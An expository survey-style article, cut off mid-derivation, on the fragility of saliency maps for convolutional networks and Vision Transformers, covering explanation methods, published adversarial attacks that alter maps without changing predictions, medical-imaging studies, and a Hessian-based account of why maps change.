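# Fragility of saliency maps under adversarial perturbation in convolutional networks and Vision Transformers

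## What is a saliency map, and when is it called fragile?

A saliency map is an array of scores, one per pixel or patch of an image, that estimates how much each part of the image mattered to a neural network's choice of class. People who build or audit classifiers use these maps to check whether a network relied on the object or on something incidental, like the background. A map is called fragile when a change to the image that is too small to notice greatly alters the map but not the predicted class. Researchers first studied the problem in convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of small sliding filters, and later in Vision Transformers, which cut the image into patches and mix information between them.

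Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took a photograph of a trailer truck that a convolutional network classified correctly and changed each pixel by at most 8 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. The altered picture looked the same as the original, and the network still labelled it "trailer truck". But the focus of the saliency map moved to a cloud above the truck in all three types of map they tried. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, even produced an image whose map reads "this explanation was manipulated".

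Ghorbani and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses a tumour classifier's saliency map to choose where to take a biopsy. If two indistinguishable scans are both correctly labelled "malignant" but their maps mark different tissue, the label doesn't help the doctor much in choosing the site.

### Maps computed from the class score

A classifier turns an image x, which is just a long list of pixel values, into one score Sᵢ(x) for each class i. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

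Pᵢ = exp(Sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ)

The network predicts the class with the highest score. Saliency methods mostly explain this score rather than the softmax probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), which brought saliency maps to deep image classifiers, used scores because the probability of a class can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. From here on, S(x) without an index means the score of the class being explained, normally the predicted one.

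Their starting point was a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of each weight tells how much its pixel counts. A deep network is far from linear. Close to any particular image, however, a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives of the score. So the **plain gradient** map is

mapᵢ = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

For a colour image, the map keeps the largest of the three channel values at each pixel. One backward pass through the network computes all the derivatives. A high value marks a pixel where a small change would change the class score a lot. The map also carries information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used it to draw boxes around objects without training on any object locations, and had a 46.4% error rate in a 2013 localisation contest. The winner, which did train on locations, had a 29.9%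 error rate.

Sensitivity is not quite the same thing as contribution. **Gradient times input** aims at contribution:

mapᵢ = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, describe this product as a first-order estimate of how the score would change if the input went to zero. The estimate is exact in a linear model.

Both formulas use derivatives at a single point, which causes trouble wherever the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with ReLU, the standard activation function, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Let f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2, f climbs from 0 to 1 by the halfway point and then stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the only input there is gets no credit for the output. Their remedy, **integrated gradients**,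 picks a baseline x′ (for images, usually solid black), moves in a straight line from the baseline to the image, and averages the gradient along the way:

mapᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a credit of 1, which is the whole change in f. The scores of integrated gradients always add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points along the path approximates the integral.

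*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presents **DeepLIFT**, which also compares the image with a baseline, called a reference, but does not follow the path between them. It runs both through the network, records the difference in each neuron's activation, and passes credit backward in proportion to those differences. For an activation function with input x and output y, its Rescale rule uses the ratio Δy/Δx where ordinary backpropagation uses the derivative.

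The effect is clearest at a threshold, as in a neuron that outputs zero until x reaches 10 and x − 10 after that. Gradient times input gives x a score of 0 at x = 9.99 and 10.01 at x = 10.01, although the output rises by only 0.01. DeepLIFT, with a reference of zero, gives scores of 0 and 0.01, which match the output. However, Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the ratios DeepLIFT uses don't obey the chain rule of calculus, so two networks that compute the same function can receive different DeepLIFT maps.

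**Layer-wise relevance propagation** works backward too. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, begin with the output itself as the total relevance and hand it down one layer at a time, so that every layer's relevance adds up to the same total. If neuron k holds relevance Rₖ, then a neuron i that feeds it, with activation aᵢ and connection weight wᵢₖ, receives

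Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

If one input contributes 3 to a neuron and another contributes 1, the first receives three quarters of the neuron's relevance. Bach and colleagues define the method as a set of constraints that many variants satisfy. Dombrowski and colleagues, for instance, count only positive weights in most layers. Shrikumar and colleagues showed that in networks with piecewise linear activations such as ReLU, the basic rule reduces to gradient times input if the sum in the denominator includes the bias terms.

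**Grad-CAM** takes derivatives with respect to an inner layer and never goes back to the pixels. The last convolutional layer of a network holds a stack of feature maps Aₖ, each a small grid that records where some learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the class score over the Z cells of each grid to get a weight, then add up the weighted grids:

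αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

The final ReLU drops regions with a negative influence, which probably belong to other classes. For the convolutional networks AlexNet and VGG, the resulting map is only 14 by 14 cells, so it looks blurry when enlarged to the size of the image. But it is specific to a class. For a picture with a cat and a dog, the "cat" and "dog" maps differ, whereas Selvaraju and colleagues found that the sharper pixel-level maps look nearly the same for both.

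### How a Vision Transformer uses attention

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer, which cuts an image of height H and width W into N = HW/P² square patches of P by P pixels. A 224 by 224 image with 16-pixel patches gives a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, called a token, and the network adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position. The network also adds a class token, which doesn't represent any patch. The classifier uses only the final state of this class token.

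Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. For the attention step the layer computes three vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. The better the query of token i matches the key of token j, the more of token j's value flows to token i. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and d for the length of a query, the step is

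A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), output = AV

The softmax acts on each row of A separately, so the entries in a row are positive and sum to one. Row i gives each token's share in the output for token i. Each layer runs several of these steps, called heads, in parallel. The base-size Vision Transformer has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so a single image produces 144 attention matrices of 197 by 197 entries. A residual connection adds each step's input to its output, so a token's earlier content can pass forward.

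**Raw attention** uses these matrices directly as saliency maps. It takes the class token's row from one layer, usually the last, reshapes the patch entries into the 14 by 14 grid, and enlarges the grid to the size of the image. The resulting map can mislead because the tokens have already exchanged a lot of information by the last layer. A large weight on the token that began as the top-left patch applies to all the information that token has accumulated, which may have come from anywhere in the image.

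Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tested how well raw attention reflects each word's importance in a six-layer language model. They blanked out each word in turn and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Across 2,000 sentences, the class token's raw attention in the last layer had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these changes. Their alternative, **attention rollout**, reached 0.71.

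Rollout follows the information through all the layers. It averages the attention matrices of a layer over the heads to get W, then mixes W half and half with the identity matrix I to account for the residual connection:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Multiplying these matrices, from the last layer down to the first, gives the share of each original token in each final token. For example, suppose there are two tokens, the class token and one patch, and two layers with the same attention, where W has rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8). Then A has rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9), and the product of the two layers has rows (0.66, 0.34) and (0.17, 0.83).

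The class token's row is the saliency map, so the patch gets 0.34. This is the sum of two routes by which the patch's content reaches the class token. The content either moves to the class token in the first layer and stays there in the second (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16), or stays in the patch's token in the first layer and moves to the class token in the second (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18).

Rollout is a simple calculation that ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward networks and assumes that attention combines linearly from layer to layer. Abnar and Zuidema advise caution, and their second test suggests why. On a pretrained sentiment classifier, the last layer's correlation with input gradients rose only from 0.09 for raw attention to 0.13 for rollout. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats the result as an approximation of how attention spreads information, distinct from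 what the hidden states do. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) still uses rollout on Vision Transformers because it stays close to the network's own forward computation, but notes that the map is the same for every class.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, set out to fix that last problem. Their method, **Transformer Attribution**, weights each attention matrix by its bearing on one particular class before multiplying the layers together. For each layer it computes

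Ā = I + mean over heads of (G ⊙ R)⁺

Here G holds the gradients of the class output with respect to the attention weights, and R holds relevance scores from a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that they adapted to Transformers. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and the plus sign sets negative products to zero. The product of the Ā matrices over all layers plays the role of the rollout, and again the class token's row is the map. (In the same notation they write rollout as I plus the averaged attention, without the halves. This changes the scale of the map and leaves the ranking of the patches alone.)

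On 4,276 ImageNet images with annotated object outlines, Transformer Attribution scored 62% for overlap with the outlines, against 55% for rollout and 46% for raw attention. Most of that gain doesn't depend on multiplying across layers, since a variant that uses only the layer nearest the output still scored 60%. Overlap is limited evidence that a map shows what the network used, because the network may well have used the background.

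### The attack as an optimisation problem

With M(x) for the saliency map of image x, and δ for the change to the image, a map attack solves this problem:

maximise D(M(x), M(x + δ)) over all δ

subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and class(x + δ) = class(x)

D is some measure of the distance between two maps. The ℓ∞ norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, and ε is the perturbation budget, 8 in the truck example. Some studies instead limit the total length of δ (the ℓ2 norm). Ghorbani and colleagues, who proposed this formulation, first scale every map so that its scores sum to one. Otherwise an attack could increase D just by making all the scores larger, which might leave the ranking of pixels unchanged.

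There is also a targeted form, in which the attacker wants a particular map T. Dombrowski and colleagues look for the δ that minimises

‖M(x + δ) − T‖² + γ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖²

where g is the network's full vector of outputs and γ sets how strongly a change in those outputs counts against the solution. This asks for more than an unchanged class, because all the outputs have to stay close to what they were. It asks for it through a penalty, however, so an attacker still has to check the result.

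A saliency map is fragile in this sense if a single harmful δ exists within the budget, even if nearly all other changes of the same size are harmless. Stability, by contrast, must hold for every change within the budget. In *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) treat a Vision Transformer's attention vector as its saliency map, and require that a set share of the top-scoring entries stay on top for every change up to a given size. A failed attack doesn't establish stability, because a better attack might have succeeded.

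A prediction attack looks for a δ within the budget that makes the classifier output the wrong class, whatever happens to the map. Christian Szegedy and colleagues demonstrated such attacks in 2013, some years before anyone targeted the maps. Map attacks may be harder to detect in use, because someone who monitors only the predicted labels will see nothing unusual. Another kind of attack alters the network instead of the image. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) retrained the weights so that the maps became misleading across a whole set of validation images, which lowered top-1 accuracy by about 2 percentage points and top-5 accuracy by about 1.

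### How to measure the change in a map

An attack result is only as informative as the measure behind it, and studies differ in which one they report.

**Top-k intersection** is the share of the k highest-scoring pixels that are still among the k highest after the change. If a map of four pixels goes from (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4), the top two pixels change from the first and second to the third and fourth, so the top-2 intersection is 0. The choice of k affects how to read the score because it changes the overlap expected by chance. On ImageNet, Ghorbani and colleagues use the top 1,000 pixels, about 2% of a 224 by 224 image, so two unrelated maps would share about 2% of their top pixels by chance. On the 32 by 32 images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, they use the top 100, so the overlap expected by chance is about 10%.

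**Spearman rank correlation** uses the whole ordering of the pixels. It replaces each score by its rank and then measures how well the two lists of ranks agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. With n pixels, no ties, and dᵢ for the change in rank of pixel i, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

In the four-pixel example the ranks go from (1, 2, 3, 4) to (4, 3, 2, 1). The squared differences are 9, 1, 1 and 9, which sum to 20, so ρ = 1 − 120/60 = −1.

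**Pearson correlation** measures how close the scores themselves come to a straight-line relationship, and it can disagree sharply with Spearman. If a map of three pixels changes from (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) to (0.97, 0.01, 0.02), the Pearson correlation stays above 0.999 while Spearman drops to 0.5, because two pixels with very low scores have swapped ranks. Many such swaps can occur in a map with tens of thousands of pixels. None of these measures perfectly matches a person's judgment of whether two maps are different.

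**Structural similarity** comes from the study of image quality. It compares two maps through a small sliding window, combining how closely their average values, contrast, and patterns match at each position. Identical maps score 1. The measure works on any pair of images, so Dombrowski and colleagues use it to compare the altered map with its target and the altered photograph with the original. A successful attack scores high on both. They also report Pearson correlation and mean squared error (the average squared difference between values).

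**Intersection-over-union** turns each map into a region by keeping only the scores above some threshold, then divides the area the two regions share by their combined area. The comparison of Transformer maps with object outlines above used the average of this measure, which works equally well for comparing a map before and after an attack. It gives lower values than top-k intersection on the same maps. If both regions contain k pixels and share half of them, the top-k intersection is 50%, but the intersection-over-union is only a third.

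## What have attacks on convolutional networks shown?

The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) credits Ghorbani and colleagues with the first adversarial attack on explanation methods. They showed, as did Dombrowski and colleagues two years later, that someone who knows a convolutional network's weights can drastically change its saliency maps without changing the predicted label. Later studies have mostly examined whether an attacker can do this with less knowledge of the network, and whether the effect also occurs with medical images and newer networks.

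### Pushing the map off the important pixels

Ghorbani and colleagues tried three versions of D, the distance between the old and new maps, again scaling M to sum to one.

- The **top-k attack** uses D = −Σ M(x + δ)ᵢ, summed over the k pixels that scored highest in the original map. It drains the score from the pixels that mattered most.
- The **mass-centre attack** uses D = ‖C(x + δ) − C(x)‖₂, where C is the average position of all pixels, weighted by their scores. It moves the bulk of the map as far as possible across the image.
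- The **targeted attack** uses D = Σ M(x + δ)ᵢ, summed over a region that the attacker picks. It piles score onto that region.

An attack might change the saliency map for a row of four pixels, numbered 1 to 4, from (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4). The total score of the original top two pixels falls from 0.7 to 0.3, which is the kind of drop the top-k attack is designed to produce. The centre of mass moves from position 2 to position 3, which is the kind of shift the mass-centre attack is designed to produce. If the attacker had chosen the last pixel as the target region, its share would have risen from 0.1 to 0.4.

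The search is the same for all three. At each step the attacker computes the gradient of D with respect to the image, moves every pixel by 0.5 brightness levels in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clips any pixel whose total change exceeds the budget ε. With ε = 8, a pixel can reach the limit in 16 steps, but the search runs for 300. The attacker then considers every visited image that still receives the original label and keeps the one with the largest D.

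The attack needs full access to the network because the attacker has to differentiate the saliency map. The predicted label is guaranteed to stay the same because the search never selects an image with a different label. The search doesn't constrain the network's confidence, but Ghorbani and colleagues report that confidence did not change significantly.

The attacks targeted SqueezeNet, a small pretrained convolutional network, and used 512 randomly chosen ImageNet images that it classified correctly. The saliency maps came from plain gradients, integrated gradients (with 100 points along the path) and DeepLIFT. The perturbation budget ε went up to 8. The baseline shifted every pixel by +ε or −ε at random.

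At ε = 8, the random-sign baseline left less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels in place on average, for all three kinds of map. Ghorbani and colleagues note, however, that random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps. So a map can lose most of its top pixels to near neighbours and still look much the same to a person. A low top-k intersection means little without a comparison to random noise of the same size.

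The chosen perturbations changed the maps far more than the random ones did, as measured by top-1,000 intersection and rank correlation. The top-k and mass-centre attacks were about equally strong on those two measures, but the mass-centre attack changed the maps more visibly. Ghorbani and colleagues added a third measure, the distance the centre of mass moved, and found that it tracked visible change best. There are no averages for the targeted attack, because each image needs its own target region. The evidence for it is a set of examples, including the truck whose map moved to a cloud.

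Integrated gradients held up best on all three measures, though the attacks still changed these maps considerably. One likely reason is that the method averages gradients at 100 points, so the attacker has to change many of them at once. In a smaller run on 100 images, the attacks also worked on deep Taylor decomposition, a method related to layer-wise relevance propagation, so the effect isn't confined to maps that are directly gradients.

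On CIFAR-10, the attacks again had more effect than random noise, but less than they had on ImageNet images. Ghorbani and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that fragility grows with the number of input values. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, compared with about 150,000 for a 224 by 224 image. It would be easy to read too much into this comparison, though.

 The two datasets also had different networks: for CIFAR-10, Ghorbani and colleagues trained a model of their own, which reached 73% accuracy.

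Influence functions, which explain a prediction by identifying the training images that contributed most to it, have shown the same weakness. For a classifier that distinguishes roses from sunflowers, on average only 2 of the 5 most influential training images stayed in the top 5 after a single-step perturbation with ε = 8. In one example, the network classified the perturbed image as a sunflower with even higher confidence than before, but the most influential training images were now pink and red roses.

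### Replacing the map with a chosen one

Ghorbani and colleagues could distort a saliency map or shift it toward a chosen region. Dombrowski and colleagues showed that an attacker could control the whole map. In each run, they drew two random images from the ImageNet test set and used one image's saliency map as the target. They then altered the other image by gradient descent on their two-part loss for targeted attacks. In one example, a photograph of a dog ends up with the saliency map of a cat photograph.

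They did this for 100 images with each of six map methods on VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network. Four were the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. The fifth, guided backpropagation, sets negative parts of the gradient to zero on the way back through each activation function. The sixth, pattern attribution, multiplies the network's weights by learned patterns before it propagates backward. With all six methods, the altered image's map closely resembled the target.

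Every altered image kept its class, and the median length of the change in the output vector was on the order of 10⁻³ for every method. Confidence also changed little. This is a stronger result than an unchanged label, because even a monitor that tracked the probabilities of all the classes would have registered almost no change.

Dombrowski and colleagues limited the size of the perturbation less strictly than the earlier study did. They set no fixed ε, and their loss has no term for perturbation size. They compared the altered photographs with the originals afterwards, by eye and by several similarity measures, and found them very similar. This supports the claim that the change is hard to see, but without a fixed ε it is difficult to say whether the attack is stronger or weaker than one with ε = 8.

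They obtained comparable results for plain gradient maps on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. The attack took 4,000 steps on AlexNet and 2,000 on the other two, compared with 1,500 on VGG-16. Since these networks differ considerably in design, the weakness is unlikely to be specific to one architecture. They also attacked relevance propagation maps on CIFAR-10, using a VGG-16 with about 92% test accuracy, but they show only two example images. The attacker again had full access to the weights.

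### Why the search needs a smoother network

The same problem arose in both studies. To change a map by gradient descent, the attacker needs the map's derivative. A gradient map is already a derivative of the class score, so its derivative is a second derivative, which is zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network.

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its plain gradient map stays exactly the same while the image moves within one piece, and jumps when the image crosses into another. Within a piece, the map's local derivative is zero, so an optimiser can't use it to find the jumps, even if a completely different map is a short distance away.

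Both groups therefore replaced ReLU with softplus while they searched:

softplus(x) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(βx))

This function closely approximates ReLU when β is large, but it rounds off ReLU's corner. Its slope, 1/(1 + exp(−βx)), rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so its second derivative is never exactly zero.

The choice of β involves a trade-off. At x = 0.1, ReLU has a slope of 1 and a second derivative of 0. Softplus with β = 10 has a second derivative of about 2 there, which is large enough to guide the optimiser, but its slope is only 0.73. With β = 100 the slope is above 0.9999, but the second derivative is only about 0.005. Dombrowski and colleagues raised β from 10 to 100 during the search for every method except relevance propagation, whose rules do not depend explicitly on the second derivative. This gave slightly better results than a fixed β, though the attack did not require it. For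 DenseNet-121 they raised it from 30 to 300, because at smaller values the softplus network's maps no longer resembled those of the original.

Both groups used the softplus network only to find the perturbation. They then tested the finished image on the original ReLU network, and the attacks still worked. Both groups attribute the fragility itself to how sharply the gradient turns as the input changes. A gradient-based attack run directly on a ReLU network may fail because its search direction is zero, and that failure would not show that the map is stable.

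### Attacks with less knowledge or fewer pixels

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each image, so the attacker needs the image in advance. Ehsani Oskouie and Farnia (2022), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Susceptible to Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for a single δ that changes the maps of many images. They chose δ to maximise the average distance between the original and perturbed maps over a set of training images, then added it to test images not used in the search.

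The search starts at δ = 0, where the two maps are identical. The distance between them is at its minimum there, so its gradient is zero and gives the search no direction to follow. Ehsani Oskouie and Farnia therefore add a little random noise to the images. Their UPI-Grad algorithm uses gradient ascent to increase the average distance directly. Their UPI-PCA algorithm computes the direction in which each image's map changes fastest, then finds the single direction that best aligns with all of these.

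They measure change by dividing the length of the difference between the two maps by the length of the original map, so 0 means no change and larger values mean more change. The results below are for Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Perturbation | VGG-16, plain gradient | VGG-16, integrated gradients | MobileNet, plain gradient | MobileNet, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
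| Random, the same for all images | 0.407 | 0.277 | 0.665 | 0.528 |
| Universal, chosen to change the class | 0.540 | 0.408 | 0.699 | 0.581 |
| Universal, chosen to change the map (UPI-Grad) | 0.598 | 0.531 | 0.719 | 0.676 |
| Chosen separately for each image | 0.777 | 0.749 | 0.783 | 0.754 |

On VGG-16, the universal perturbation's effect is roughly halfway between that of random noise and that of an attack tailored to each image. For the plain gradient on MobileNet, it adds little because random noise alone already produces a score of 0.665. UPI-Grad outperformed UPI-PCA on Tiny-ImageNet, but for a two-layer convolutional network on handwritten digits, UPI-PCA outperformed both UPI-Grad and the attacks tailored to each image.

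This is weaker evidence of fragility than it first appears, because the optimisation does not constrain the predicted class and the reported scores measure only the maps. If a perturbation changes the label, the new map explains a different class, so a large difference is unsurprising. In the second row of the table, a perturbation designed to change labels altered the maps nearly as much as one designed to alter maps, so some of the effect in the third row may also come from changed labels. The attacker still needs the network's weights to design δ, but not the image that will receive it.

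Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Attacks for Manipulating Explanations in Deep Neural Network Models*, limited how many input values could change and kept the predictions unchanged. Their algorithm altered fewer values than a standard gradient attack with a limit on that number, yet produced larger differences between the maps. They could also remove the k most important features from the top of the original map by changing fewer than k input features. This is consistent with how gradient maps work, since the derivative at one pixel depends on the values of many others. A check for faint noise spread over the whole picture would be the wrong test for this attack, because the changes are confined to a small number of values.

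An attacker doesn't need access to the weights either. Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022), in *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, assumed an attacker who can submit images and see only the network's outputs and the saliency map. Their algorithm, AttaXAI, uses an evolution strategy, which tries random variations of the image and moves toward those that do better. This doesn't require the map's derivative, so the attack works even though ReLU's second derivative is zero almost everywhere. They tested it with VGG-16 on ImageNet and CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes), MobileNet on CIFAR-100, and Inception-v3 on ImageNet.

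The attack in *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, like that of Dombrowski and colleagues, aimed to produce an arbitrary target map. The paper reports that the probabilities of all the classes stayed virtually identical and that the perturbation was usually invisible to the eye. This is probably the most realistic of these threats, since a service that returns a saliency map with every prediction gives an attacker everything the method requires. A service that returns only the label would not be open to this attack.

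### Medical images and newer networks

The standard example of harm is a doctor misled by a saliency map, and two groups have tested attacks on medical images. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues trained DenseNet-121 and ResNet-152 to detect five findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, on chest X-rays from the public CheXpert dataset. With full access to the networks, they perturbed each of 202 test images to shift its map to a square in the top right corner, which has no diagnostic interest. They attacked seven map methods this way, including the plain gradient, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM.

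The maps moved as intended. On average, their structural similarity to the original maps was at most 0.51. Their similarity to the corner square was 0.65 for Grad-CAM and at least 0.82 for the other six methods. Grad-CAM's lower score may be partly due to its coarse grid, which reproduces a sharp-edged square poorly. Another experiment, with a ResNet-50 on brain tumour scans, led to similar conclusions.

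The networks' overall performance stayed the same, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.88 before and after the attack. This number is the chance that the network scores a random image with the finding above a random image without it. It summarizes the whole test set, so individual predictions could still have changed. In the one case the paper describes in detail, the probability of a collapsed lung region stayed consistent with the original 58.1%.

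Zhang and colleagues measured stability by the correlation between changes in the prediction and changes in the map, which was 0.12 or less. The attack was designed to change the map without changing the prediction, so a low correlation is expected when it succeeds and adds little here. They also tested the opposite case, where the prediction changes and the map does not. They tested a commercial prototype only in this second case, so its maps have not been shown to change while the prediction stays fixed.

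Two radiologists then looked at 270 pairs of original and altered X-rays, 150 of them from the attack on the maps, and tried to pick the altered image in each pair. The reader with 15 years of experience was right in 44.8% of pairs and the one with 2 years in 23.3%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the changes are difficult to spot. The first reader's score seems to support this, since guessing would give about 50%, but the second reader's score is far below that. If both readers had to choose an image in every pair, the second must have seen some difference and mistaken the altered image for the original. So the study shows that the readers couldn't identify the altered images, but not that the pairs looked identical.

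Most of these results come from networks designed in 2017 or earlier. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues included ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022, alongside ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and VGG-16. They fine-tuned all four on skin lesion photographs, retinal scans and children's chest X-rays, and tested eight map methods, including FinerCAM, from 2025. Other recent work includes *eXIAA* (2025), which compares a ResNet-18 with a Vision Transformer.

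Their attack is a version of the top-k attack with full access to the network, 100 steps, and a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the 8/255 used in the truck example. They ran it on 100 images for each saliency-map method. The search keeps an altered image only if the network still gives it the original label. The loss also includes a small term that rewards a high probability for the original class, which discourages a new label but still allows the probability to change.

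On the skin lesion photographs, the average structural similarity between the maps before and after the attack was:

| Map | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

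SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, changed least. ConvNeXt, the newer network, brought no general improvement. Its plain gradient maps had the lowest similarity of the four networks on the retinal scans and chest X-rays, and tied for the lowest on skin lesions.

Integrated gradients also did not keep the lead in Repetto and colleagues' experiments that they had in those of Ghorbani and colleagues. DeepLIFT had higher structural similarity than integrated gradients in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and dataset. The older finding isn't necessarily wrong, because the two studies use different images, networks and measures, and Repetto and colleagues also discard all negative scores before they compare maps. But it doesn't seem safe to rank map methods from one set of experiments.

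The results also depend on the measure used. Repetto and colleagues propose one that averages each map over 3 by 3 blocks of pixels before comparing, so that moving a score to a neighbouring pixel lowers the similarity less. On this measure the plain gradient does nearly as well as SmoothGrad on ResNet-50 (0.75 against 0.78 on skin lesions) and slightly better on VGG-16 (0.70 against 0.67). Much of the damage to plain gradient maps may therefore be scores moving between nearby pixels, as with the random noise in the SqueezeNet experiments. However, two unrelated grainy maps would also score well above zero after this averaging, so a value like 0.75 is hard to interpret. ConvNeXt again did worst, with plain gradient scores between 0.44 and 0.49 on the three datasets.

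Repetto and colleagues also measured how ordinary image degradation changes the maps. For Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, similarity on the skin lesion images was 0.92 after a reduction in contrast, 0.71 after JPEG compression and 0.68 after speckle noise, compared with 0.53 under attack. For ConvNeXt, a newer network, the figures were 0.60, 0.45 and 0.38, compared with 0.33 under attack, so speckle noise disturbed its maps almost as much as the attack did. Speckle noise also lowered ConvNeXt's accuracy from 93% to 75%, which means that some of those maps explain a different class. The contrast reduction gives clearer evidence, because accuracy stayed at 93% and the maps still changed substantially.

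## Why can the map change when the prediction does not?

A network's prediction depends on how high the class score is, while a gradient-based map depends on how steeply that score rises with each pixel. Two images can have the same score and very different slopes. Two pixels are enough to show this. Let the score be

S(x₁, x₂) = (1/β) ln(exp(βx₁) + exp(βx₂))

with β = 100. This is a smooth version of "take the larger of the two pixels". It equals x₂ + softplus(x₁ − x₂), so it is also a very small softplus network.

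At (1.00, 0.98), the gradient is about (0.88, 0.12), so the first pixel has most of the saliency. Changing each pixel by 0.02, to (0.98, 1.00), changes the gradient to about (0.12, 0.88), and the second pixel then has most of the saliency. The score is 1.0013 at both points.

With β = 1, the same change moves the gradient only from (0.505, 0.495) to (0.495, 0.505), so the map hardly changes. The score is again the same at both points. The map changes much more with β = 100 because that function bends sharply where the two pixels are equal, and the perturbation crosses the bend.

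### The Hessian and the perturbation

For any smooth score and any small perturbation δ, the change in the gradient is approximately

∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ Hδ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the gradient at pixel i changes as pixel j changes. Ghorbani and colleagues base their explanation of fragility on this approximation.

In the two-pixel example, the Hessian is βp(1 − p) times a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), where p is the first entry of the gradient. For β = 1, the formula predicts that each entry of the gradient will change by 0.01, which is correct. For β = 100, it predicts 0.42, but the actual change is 0.76. The prediction is too low because it uses the Hessian at the starting point, and the Hessian more than doubles on the way to the bend.

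The exact change in the gradient is the sum of the Hessian's effect along the whole path. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) use this in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* to show that if the norm of the Hessian (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) never exceeds H*, the gradient changes by at most H* times the length of the path. With β = 100, H* is 50 and the straight path is 0.028 long, so the bound is 1.41, while the actual change is 1.08.

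A perturbation can change the plain gradient map only if the model is nonlinear. In a linear model S = w·x, the gradient is w for every image and the Hessian is zero, so the map stays the same. A gradient-times-input map does change under a perturbation δ, but only by wᵢδᵢ at pixel i, which is that pixel's contribution to the change in the score.

The same reasoning may also help explain why integrated gradients held up best in the SqueezeNet experiments. When the attacker moves the image by δ, a point that lies a fraction α of the way along the line from the baseline to the image moves by only αδ. Points near the baseline therefore barely move, and their gradients barely change.

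### Why the number of pixels matters

Many tiny changes can add up. To show how, Ghorbani and colleagues use the simplest nonlinear model, S = φ(w·x), which passes one weighted sum of the pixels through a smooth function φ. By the chain rule,

∇S = φ′(w·x) w

Hδ = φ″(w·x) (w·δ) w

Dividing the second line by the first at pixel i cancels wᵢ and leaves the relative change in that pixel's gradient:

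(w·δ) × φ″(w·x) / φ′(w·x)

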